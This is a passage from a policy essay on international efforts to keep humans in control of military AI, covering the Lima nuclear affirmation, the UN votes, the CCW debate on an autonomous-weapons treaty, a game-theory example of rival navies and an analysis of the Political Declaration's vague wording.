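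This seems odd at first, because the resolution builds on what four of them had already affirmed. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. It also quotes with approval the British and French commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", yet both countries voted against it.

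The resolution's scope is part of the explanation. The presidents in Lima affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems themselves, which include sensors, communications links and planning software. A government that uses AI to sort satellite images could easily keep the Lima promise and still worry about how others would read the Assembly's demand. This explains China's abstention reasonably well, but it is less convincing for Britain, France and the United States, whose earlier commitments went well beyond the final decision.

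According to RSIS, those three objected instead that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. The complaint has some basis, since the resolution recognises opportunities only for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has dismantled its weapons. It does not mention software that might detect a false alarm sooner or give a president more time to think. Still, such an omission would normally justify an abstention or an amendment, and it seems a weak reason to vote against a principle they had already published.

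The Assembly also urged nuclear powers that had not yet done so to adopt and publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to state that AI-enabled systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invited them to tell other states how they put this into practice, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. A government that has affirmed the principle may still not want to discuss which of its systems the principle covers. Pakistan objected that the resolution overlooked how much nuclear states differ in running these systems and in what they disclose. It also thought the text was too narrow, since AI creates nuclear risks outside command and control.

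The most general explanation is a dispute over who writes the rules. Russia argued that the subject was premature for the General Assembly because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition that even non-binding resolutions can create expectations, and that the nuclear states wanted to guard against this. Their reading fits the pattern of votes better than the complaint about benefits does. The supporters had also tied the principle to disarmament. They demanded human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and called disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. Britain can promise to keep its nuclear weapons under human control without conceding that it ought to give them up, but voting for this text would have made that harder.

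The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session. The same division appeared that December, when the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reported that the 75 countries committed to the ban called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference.

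These votes are fairly good evidence for starting with the strongest powers. They suggest that the nuclear states will make this promise to one another, or on their own, sooner than they will accept it from a majority that doesn't have the weapons. If Russia's objection is sincere, it also suggests that a next step could be to use the regular consultations that the five NPT nuclear powers already hold. Sullivan had aimed his 2023 proposal at the same group. The non-nuclear states can fairly reply that a nuclear war would kill their citizens too, and that a promise between two presidents gives them no way to ask whether anyone is keeping it.

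### Whether the promise is cheap

The obvious objection to the Lima affirmation is that if no government wants a machine to launch its nuclear weapons, a promise not to allow it changes no one's behaviour. The presidents would then have put their effort into the one problem that didn't need an agreement. Sullivan came close to conceding that premise when he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk.

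A supporter can accept all of this and still defend the promise because of its timing. Governments find it easier to give up a capability before they have built it, when no military service depends on it and no contractor lobbies for it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 not to place nuclear weapons on the deep seabed, where neither had put any. Critics thought that treaty gave up just as little, but it closed off an option that might have looked more attractive later.

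The premise is also weaker than it seems. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the system's designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the last step to a small crew of officers in a bunker. In 2019, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article by the American nuclear strategy writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to answer an attack. Few people in Washington took up the idea, but the time pressure the article described remains.

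In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz identify a motive for automating nuclear launch other than speed, which is to make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited prize is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal and everyone knows the leader could still back down. Handing the launch to an automatic system removes that option. The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that, in general, a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to choose. On this reasoning, a reckless government might want an automated system because it is dangerous.

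Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in preregistered survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and makes a nuclear threat. In some versions Russia would use an automated launch system, while in others the threat left humans in charge or was ambiguous. Automation could increase both how credible participants found the threat and how willing they were to back down.

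The experiment has clear limits. Members of parliament answering a questionnaire may not react as a prime minister would in a crisis, and the scenario tells them what kind of system Russia has. A real government would have to convince its enemies that the system was switched on and that nobody could quietly switch it off, which is difficult for a state that keeps its launch arrangements secret. The study also measures only how targets react to such a threat, not whether any leader would accept the risk of making one. Even so, a Russian government might hope to frighten people like these British legislators, and their answers make it hard to maintain that automated launch appeals to no one.

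A government that affirms human control over nuclear launch gives up a possible means of coercion, the threat of automated launch. To make that threat later, it would have to contradict itself in public, because the threat works only if the other side knows about it. This kind of breach would therefore be unusually visible, even though outsiders currently have little prospect of inspecting the launch systems themselves. But a leader desperate enough to threaten automatic nuclear war is unlikely to be held back by an old summit statement, and breaking it might even make the threat more convincing. The Estonian scenario also concerns Russia, which made none of the affirmations that the General Assembly quoted in resolution 80/23.

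Other critics accept that machine launch is a real danger but see a larger one in armed forces bringing AI into the work that comes before a launch decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball to an assembly of Nobel laureates, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 described AI as "now integral" to his command's mission, where it helps to analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball worries that the resulting speed may weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, made a related point at a New York forum described in Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He warned that fast processing could shorten deliberation and leave fewer chances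 to calm a crisis, though he accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately.

The Lima sentence doesn't cover either danger, because neither involves a machine giving the order. Petrov would have been a much weaker check in 1983 if his screen had shown only a countdown and a high-confidence conclusion.

Supporters of the narrow approach could reply that a first limit need not cover the worst danger as long as the parties will accept it, and that Washington and Beijing can extend it once they are used to discussing the subject. But their interests coincide less closely in the areas an extension would have to cover. Both countries want faster and better warning of an attack, and each would be reluctant to slow its own analysis without knowing that the other had done the same.

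## The case that only a treaty will constrain states

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons start with the weapons that armies fire every day, which a promise about nuclear launch does not cover. The best-known group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, makes much the same case in more careful language. In August 2026, its president and António Guterres renewed their joint appeal for binding rules. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding text at the CCW conference that November.

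The Stop Killer Robots coalition does not oppose every voluntary norm. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on "Artificial intelligence"* supports "legal and other norms" that keep humans in control of force. But its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) argues that a binding instrument is "the only effective way to start". REAIM's defenders propose the opposite order, in which law comes last, if at all.

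### Four complaints about voluntary statements

The simplest complaint is that the statements prohibit nothing. Stop Killer Robots called the Call to Action from The Hague "vague and incoherent", according to Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon's directive 'the most backwards position'*. Three years later, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the leaders gathering in A Coruña that "unenforceable guidelines" would not be enough. The complaint accurately describes the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents, though the Lima sentence does rule something out. To answer it, a defender of the statements would have to name a weapon that an endorsing government cancelled, or a use it gave up, because of the statement it had endorsed.

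Israel used software in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and the United States used similar tools in Iraq and Syria to find military objects. The Stop Killer Robots coalition argues that governments discussing "responsible" military AI should be able to say whether such practice is acceptable and by what criteria. If they can't, it sees "little utility" in the discussions. This seems a fair test, and the voluntary texts have not met it so far.

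Campaigners also object that voluntary statements bind only the willing. This objection has force only if it is about leaving, since no state has to join a treaty either. The United States could suspend its work on the Political Declaration without notifying anyone. A state that wants to leave the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting stops. Austria's delegate also argued that a treaty would prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting.

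How governments behave when a commitment becomes burdensome would settle this question. If they kept voluntary promises about as often as treaty obligations in such cases, the legal form would matter little. The recent record of treaties is not entirely reassuring, since several of Russia's neighbours have given notice and left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

A harsher charge is that the statements let governments look responsible while they field the systems. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to autonomous weapons now deployed in Ukraine, and to reports linking American military AI in Iran and Israeli military AI in Gaza to serious harm to civilians. But the Political Declaration permits states to field such systems, so deployment alone does not prove bad faith. It would be better evidence if a ministry answered criticism of a strike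 by citing its endorsement instead of explaining the strike. The charge would be much weaker if endorsing governments published reviews that had led them to delay or change a weapon.

Treaty talks can provide the same cover. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported rising concern that the military powers were using CCW meetings to placate campaigners and distract the public while investing heavily in weapons with less human control.

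Finally, critics complain that voluntary statements let opponents of a treaty point to an alternative. Stop Killer Robots called the Political Declaration "toxic" in 2023 and said it was meant to undermine the effort to establish a treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch complained of "flawed political declarations", as Gizmodo's *Human Rights Watch* reported, and noted that Washington was presenting the declaration as an interim step after a decade of opposing new law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, calling the plan a positive signal but an inadequate response.

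Opponents of a treaty do use voluntary norms as an argument against one. At the November 2026 conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. It is much harder to show that the Declaration changed anyone's position. If the United States had already opposed a treaty for ten years, as Wareham said, the Declaration did not cause its opposition. Support for a treaty has since grown elsewhere. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

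The complaint that the Declaration is a rival to law is therefore the weakest of the four. It would be stronger if a government dropped its support for a treaty after endorsing the Declaration, or if diplomats' records showed that undecided states had waited because of it. Human Rights Watch has not always treated declarations as rivals to law. When France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed one on autonomous weapons in September 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) quoted Wareham calling it "yet another step down the path leading to the inevitable treaty". She seems to have objected later to declarations written by governments that don't want a treaty to follow.

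### What the advocates want in law

Advocates of a treaty already have a text to work from. Between 2024 and 2026, a CCW expert group chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted a "set of elements of an instrument", and it adopted the final version by consensus in early September 2026. The elements take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. They are not a treaty, and the group's mandate left open whether they would become one.

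The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines autonomous weapons in much the usual way. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later said that whether a system counts as one depends on its capability, not its intended purpose. He also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that the machine chooses. If officers pick out a particular column of tanks and send a missile at it, the missile apparently doesn't meet the definition just because it chooses among those tanks. A drone that searches for anything matching the description of a tank does meet it.

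The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that forces cannot use lawfully for some other reason. It also forbids any attack on civilians and any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The law of armed conflict already prohibits most of this whatever the weapon, so these bans alone would add little.

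The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions so that the text does more than restate existing law. The first is a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that a machine can reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons too. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. A warship remains a military objective, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

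Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want the ban on targeting people. Panama and nine other governments had asked for one by 2021, along with a ban on systems that lack sufficient predictability or oversight, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). These proposals come much closer to a formal limit than the December draft does. A rule against machines that select people as targets leaves less room for legal dispute than a test of whether an officer adequately anticipated a weapon's effects.

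On human control, the December draft is more specific than any of the voluntary statements. It asks for the following:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself.

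An engineer can build these measures and a commander can order them, but the draft introduces them with "should", so even in a treaty they would be recommendations. In its September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked drafters to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Shortly before the group adopted the final text, Türkiye's delegate referred to its wording as "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Türkiye added that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon.

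The treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, so it would also leave out some of the practices that most alarm its supporters. A state could join it, accept every addition the ICRC wants, and still use decision support systems like the software in Gaza.

### No outside checks in the draft

Nothing in the December draft would let one state check another. Each government would review the legality of its own weapons, test them, and investigate its own incidents through "internal mechanisms". The draft encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. On this point it is weaker than the REAIM Pathways, which at least mention visits to facilities.

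A late deletion made future checking harder. The December draft told states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, and to destroy any kept for training once they were no longer needed. In den Bosch removed the equivalent paragraph on the last Thursday of the talks. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might dilute obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Inspectors usually visit factories and count stockpiles, but without that paragraph the text deals mainly with conduct in battle, where inspectors cannot go.

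The final version also dropped the references to design, development and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch, which blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. A traceable system keeps records that let an investigator work out why it struck a particular target. Without traceability, a government that suspected another of a breach might have no such records to request. Türkiye formally stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which would contain much of the evidence.

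Advocates of a treaty have not proposed outside verification. The ICRC's working paper and Stop Killer Robots' August briefing both set out what a treaty should contain, but neither includes inspections, declarations of weapons held, or any other outside check. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the provisions on traceability and accountability, which would have helped investigators, but its September statement didn't propose giving anyone outside the state access to the results.

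Tradition may be part of the explanation. The law of armed conflict relies on commanders, military lawyers, courts and investigators who arrive after the event, and the CCW has never had an inspectorate. An advocate could fairly reply that armies have largely respected the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers without inspectors. But a great many armies want autonomous drones, unlike blinding lasers, which few badly wanted.

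As drafted, the treaty would be binding but not verifiable. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would make violations somewhat easier to detect, because a captured drone with a human target profile in its software would be strong evidence of a breach. The government that built it could still claim that an operator had approved each strike, and only its own records could disprove this.

### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

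Around 100 countries favoured binding rules in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Sceptics argue that a treaty without those three, or without the other leading producers of military AI, would not limit the states that matter. Within the CCW, opponents can prevent a treaty from being adopted at all, because any of the 128 parties can block a decision. That is why the November conference gave the experts two more years to draft a text without deciding whether it would be binding.

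Stop Killer Robots answers by pointing to Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, which means 65 states, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. Human Rights Watch's count of 76 included 70 parties to the Convention, so there may already be enough votes. However, some of those governments may support negotiations only if the military powers join. Opponents could also argue that they keep a veto over the final protocol, because Article 8 says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, and states adopted the Convention by consensus. The campaign says that the exact route or forum matters less than starting, which leaves room for negotiations outside the CCW.

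Its principled answer is that if some states will not join, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". A treaty among willing states would set a standard for judging those outside it. It could also make manufacturers and allied armies wary of a banned weapon, as campaigners say the landmine ban did even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. If this is right, states outside the treaty should begin to change what they buy, export or defend in public; if they don't, the sceptics are right.

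The sceptics have a stronger case on the war in Ukraine and similar wars, because Russia would stay out of a treaty and no government facing Russian drones is likely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. But the advocates are more convincing about the spread of these weapons. Most of the countries that might buy autonomous drones over the next decade don't make them today, and a treaty that kept their armies and police forces from acquiring machines that hunt people would be worth having even if the largest producers never signed.

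The concessions of September 2026 also help advocates of a treaty answer the argument that it is valuable to include the major powers. Russia joined the consensus on the final elements, but the following week its delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new obligations and would not be the basis for a binding instrument. A treaty that both governments could sign on those terms would have more members than the one campaigners want, but it would hardly limit its members.

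## The case for keeping the rules voluntary

The United States and Russia did the most to prevent treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The United States prefers voluntary norms to new legal obligations, while Russia has called even talks on norms of "responsible" use premature. Both argue that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons. India and Türkiye support the American preference for guidelines over a treaty, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

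### The American objection to a UN process

In late 2025, American diplomats voted in the UN disarmament committee against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, then gave their bluntest case for keeping the rules voluntary. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, they warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology and over American "warfighters". They argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. They added that the United States already sets the "gold standard" because its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

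"Centralized control" is a poor description of the resolution, which only arranged the three-day exchanges in Geneva. But the Americans were objecting to where the talks might lead, and their concern had some basis, since the committee approved a further dialogue within a year. REAIM's defenders hope for this progression. Still, it is hard to see how the United States would lose control of its own forces, since no General Assembly resolution on military AI could bind them and a treaty would need the Senate's consent. The more realistic risk is that allies might adopt standards the Pentagon had not written, and then expect it to meet them in joint operations.

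The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to Trump's call for victory in a "race" for global dominance in AI. The new administration still supported at least one common text, though. Two weeks before the vote, U.S. diplomats called the CCW expert group the best forum for multilateral work on autonomous weapons and urged other governments to endorse draft articles that 11 states had backed (*Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The United States has a veto in the CCW but not in the General Assembly.

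Diplomats told Le Poidevin that the American position hardened during 2026, and that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft elements. Days after the group adopted the elements, the US delegate proposed that states keep clarifying how existing law applies and voluntarily exchange information about their practice. The delegate called such exchanges a transparency measure that would be "beneficial on its own", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate did not rule out an instrument, but said that developing one would take more annual sessions and specialist subgroups.

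Russia's objections went further, judging by the last night of the November conference. Løvold (2026) traces the wording hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he is a critic of both governments and relies partly on corridor talk. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. A government that only wanted to keep the rules voluntary could have accepted the earlier text and argued about legal form later.

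### The law that already applies

In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia argued that existing law is sufficient. It said that responsibility rests with the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use, whatever the weapon then does by itself. Russia also rejected sorting weapons into "good" and "bad", arguing that a high degree of automation makes some existing systems selective and accurate enough to comply with the law. American diplomats similarly claimed in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that robust AI will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders better information about the battlefield.

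There are good arguments for keeping the rules voluntary. The duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions already apply to any weapon, and they did not need rewriting for the guided missile. A treaty on one class of weapon would give lawyers room to argue about whether a particular drone belongs to that class. Some may also infer that whatever the treaty leaves out is allowed.

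Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, independently reached a similar position in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that a ban would rule out forms of automation that might make force more precise and spare civilians. They preferred codes of conduct that would evolve from existing legal and ethical principles. The Political Declaration is close to what they had in mind, but such codes evolve only if some government keeps working on them, and the United States has stopped doing so.

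Russia's conduct in Ukraine badly weakens its version of the argument. In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako describes small Russian drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot cut the link, so the operator keeps control throughout and can abort the attack, as Russia recommends in Geneva. Yet Russian operators have used these drones to hunt civilians. Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that these casualties had risen 120 percent in a year.

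Deliberate attacks on civilians were already war crimes, so those figures don't show a gap in the law. A government that ignores that prohibition would probably ignore a new one on autonomous drones. But the figures do undermine Russia's claim that each state can safely choose its own "forms and methods" of human control. They are also hard to reconcile with its delegate's complaint in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), that the humanitarian concerns behind proposed bans are "very often invented ones".

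Most governments at the November conference said the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, Jurist reports. The American delegate had come close to conceding this in September by listing questions the experts still had to work out, including how existing rules apply to the use of autonomous weapons and when a modified system needs a fresh legal review. If a manufacturer updates a drone's targeting software every week, the drone in flight may be quite different from the version the lawyers approved. Existing law may contain an answer, but states have not agreed on what it is. They could do so in a non-binding shared interpretation, so this gap supports the case for more work more than the case for a treaty.

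### Speed and cheating

Another argument for voluntary rules is that military technology changes faster than treaties do. India's delegate told the September meeting that the rules must keep pace with technology and should not stigmatise it. The experts needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on a set of elements, while the United States and its partners revised the whole Political Declaration in under nine months. Amending a treaty is slower still, and an amendment usually binds only the states that accept it.

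In den Bosch, the experts' chair, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If states wait, he told Reuters (2026), "we will be overtaken by technological developments". He also wanted his group's definition of autonomous weapons to last, and the American delegate praised it as flexible and clear. In general, rules about targets and effects stay applicable longer than rules about components. For example, a ban on machines that select people as targets would apply to the software of 2040 as easily as to today's.

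The timing argument is even weaker when Russia makes it. Russia (2021) called it premature to negotiate rules of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it used the same word in 2025, after more than three years of a war fought heavily with drones. Russia's objection is probably not about timing, since it stayed the same while the technology changed so much.

The argument that some countries would cheat is more serious. Suppose two air forces promise that a person will approve every drone strike. In one country, reporters, legislators and military lawyers would be likely to expose a secret automatic mode. In the other, the mode is a software setting that nobody outside the unit sees. The first air force keeps its promise and fights more slowly, while the second breaks its promise, gains an advantage and still gets credit for restraint. The argument requires only that cheating be unlikely to be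 detected, which depends on the rule and the weapon.

The second air force can also break a voluntary promise unseen, but the honest side can drop the promise as soon as it becomes suspicious, without giving notice or proving a breach. The argument for keeping the rules voluntary is therefore mostly that a state can leave them easily.

Some opponents go further and hold that an unverifiable treaty is worse than none. The United States has long objected to the lack of verification in the draft treaty on space weapons that Russia and China proposed in 2008. One danger is that a defence ministry that trusts an unverifiable treaty may cut spending on defences against weapons that a rival has secretly kept. Another is that states may keep making accusations that nobody can settle, because a wrecked truck rarely reveals whether a person or a program chose it as a target. On this view, states that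 rely on a voluntary norm at least know that they are depending on goodwill and plan accordingly.

The weight of this argument depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. A secret force of drones that hunt soldiers without supervision could decide a battle against a state that had given up its own. A rival that secretly left out the self-destruct mechanism a treaty requires would gain very little. The fear of false reassurance also assumes that defence ministries would believe an unchecked treaty, although they employ intelligence services largely to avoid relying on other states' promises.

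### If armies would do it anyway

Defenders of voluntary rules also point out that armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. A drone that ignores a recall order may come back and attack the unit that launched it. Russia's submission is good evidence of this interest in reliability. Russia is hostile to REAIM, but it said its own methods of control include realistic testing, fault tolerance, trained operators, limits on targets and area, and timely deactivation. Most of these would fit in the Political Declaration. The list doesn't prove that Russian units follow these methods, but Russia evidently didn't need the Declaration to write it.

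Self-interest gives an army reason to protect its troops from faulty machines, but weaker reason to protect people who cannot hit back. Very reliable weapons, such as the fibre-optic drones in Ukraine, help whoever aims them, whatever the target.

The argument also counts against voluntary statements. If armies would test and supervise these systems anyway, a voluntary statement is as redundant as a treaty. The best reply is that what an army wants to do often depends on what it expects its rival to do, and a public statement can change that expectation.

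In a hypothetical example, two rival navies, North and South, patrol the same strait with armed uncrewed boats. Each privately decides whether its boats need an operator's approval to fire or may fire automatically. The table gives North's payoffs, and higher numbers are better. South faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| North's choice | If South requires approval | If South allows automatic fire |
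|---|---|---|
| Require approval | 4 | 0 |
| Allow automatic fire | 3 | 2 |

Both navies do best when both require an operator's approval, because a software fault then cannot start a battle. North does worst when it alone waits for approval, since South may sink its boats first. So North will require approval if it is sure South does (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and will automate if it is sure South has automated (2 rather than 0).

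Usually North will be unsure what South will do. If it puts the probability that South requires approval at *p*, then requiring approval is worth 4*p* on average, and automatic fire is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Requiring approval is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. If each navy puts the chance at 50 percent, both will automate, although both would prefer that neither did. A joint public statement that raised each side's estimate to 80 percent would lead both to require approval. A statement that raised it from 10 to 40 percent would not change their decisions, and neither would one that raised it from 80 to 95, because both navies would have required approval already.

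Different stakes can make the statement useless. If a surprise attack would win control of the strait, automatic fire against a navy that waits might be worth 5 instead of 3. North would then do better to automate, whatever South does, even if it trusted South completely. The statement can also be useless if the other values in the original table stay the same, but automatic boats are so prone to sinking friendly ships that requiring approval is worth 3 instead of 0 when South automates. North would then require approval whatever South does, so the self-interest argument is right in this case and the statement adds nothing.

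Even with the original numbers, North has a reason to doubt South's promise. South benefits when North waits for approval, whatever South plans to do, so it would make the promise either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990. Real people seem more trusting than his reasoning suggests. In laboratory experiments that the economist Gary Charness published in 2000, most pairs reached the better outcome when one player could announce a choice beforehand. But those players had a few dollars at stake, and an admiral would want more than an announcement. South could publish its orders to crews, or run an exercise in front of North's officers, which would be much harder to fake.

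A treaty could help in the case where a surprise attack benefits the attacker. If breaking it brought South a penalty of more than one point, through sanctions or lost allies, South would again do better by requiring approval as long as North did. But the penalty applies only if somebody notices the breach, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection it would have to exceed ten points to have the same effect. This supports the sceptics' view that a treaty without checks adds little against a tempting breach, but it is as much a reason to add checks as to give up on treaties.

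Armies seem to have their own reasons to follow most of the Political Declaration's measures on testing and training, so the text mainly helps ministries that lack the expertise to write such rules themselves. A statement can do more where rival forces meet at close range and fear each other's machines, but only if the rivals themselves make it, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration. The Lima affirmation and the looser Shenzhen understanding did at least involve two rivals. The war in Ukraine looks more like a confrontation in which a surprise attack brings an advantage. Each side gains from faster drones whatever the other does, and a promise of restraint from Moscow would be unlikely to persuade Kyiv to slow its own drones.

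## Whether the wording draws a line a state could be seen to cross

The two navies in the strait could reassure each other because a promise that an operator must approve every shot has a clear meaning. If South had promised "appropriate human involvement" instead, North would have learnt almost nothing about how South's boats would behave. North would also have had trouble accusing South of cheating, since South could call almost any arrangement appropriate.

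A clause is definite if it settles who must act, what they must do or avoid, what threshold applies, and what fact would show a breach. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour settles all four, and a radar reading of 70 proves the offence. A rule that drivers should take appropriate care settles only who must act.

### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The table applies this test to the ten measures of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lettered A to J, with help from the commentary by Steene and Jenks. The last column gives the kind of fact that would prove a breach, whether or not an outsider could discover it.

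| Measure | Who must act | Required act | Threshold | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Military organisations | Adopt and implement the Declaration's principles | None | The forces have adopted no such principles |
| B | The state | Take steps, such as legal reviews, so that its forces use AI lawfully | "Appropriate" | The state has taken no steps |
| C | Senior officials | Oversee development and deployment | "High-consequence" systems; "effectively and appropriately" | No senior official considered a system that the state itself rates as high-consequence |
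| D | The state | Take proactive steps against unintended bias | "Minimize" | The state has taken no steps; a biased system is not enough |
| E | "Relevant" personnel | Take care in developing, deploying and using AI | "Appropriate" | A violation of the law of armed conflict; otherwise unclear |
| F | The state | Develop AI with methods, data and documents that its defence staff can understand and audit | "Relevant" staff | The state's own auditors cannot examine a system |
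| G | The state | Train people who use AI or approve its use | "Sufficiently" | An operator had no training |
| H | The state | Define each system's uses and design it for them | "Explicit, well-defined" | A system in service has no stated uses |
| I | The state | Test systems throughout their lives and monitor those that keep learning | "Appropriate and rigorous" | The forces fielded a system without testing it |
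| J | The state | Put safeguards against failure in place | "Appropriate" | A system has no safeguards; a missing off switch is not enough |

Nearly every entry in the last column describes a government that has done nothing to carry out the measure. An endorser clearly falls short of measure I if it fields a system it never tested, and of measure G if it lets an untrained soldier operate one. But if it tests the system badly or trains the soldier for only an afternoon, nobody can show that it has broken either measure.

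Suppose the army of an endorsing state uses targeting software that mistakes farmers for fighters, far more often in one region than in others, and a strike kills a family. The ministry can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it took proactive steps against bias, ran the tests it considered appropriate, trained the operators, and had a general approve the system before deployment. If the strike violated the law of armed conflict, critics could also cite measure E, because Steene and Jenks write that appropriate care includes obeying that law, but the strike would have been illegal even without the Declaration.

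"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures because the Declaration covers payroll programs as well as missiles, and nobody would test both to the same standard. Steene and Jenks explain that testing and safeguards should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. They also explain the other qualifiers. The drafters wrote "relevant" because different people develop, deploy and use a system. They chose "minimize" because no one can eliminate unintended bias, and "unintended" because a ministry may want some bias, for example in promotion software that favours air defence officers.

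Domestic law often relies on similar words. A driver's duty of reasonable care works because courts have spent generations deciding what is reasonable, and a judge can decide again in the next case. No court or committee interprets the Declaration, so each endorser judges its own conduct. The Declaration could have drawn lines and stayed flexible by sorting systems into classes and setting a minimum for each. For example, it could have required live trials for any weapon that chooses its own targets and left payroll programs to the ministry's discretion.

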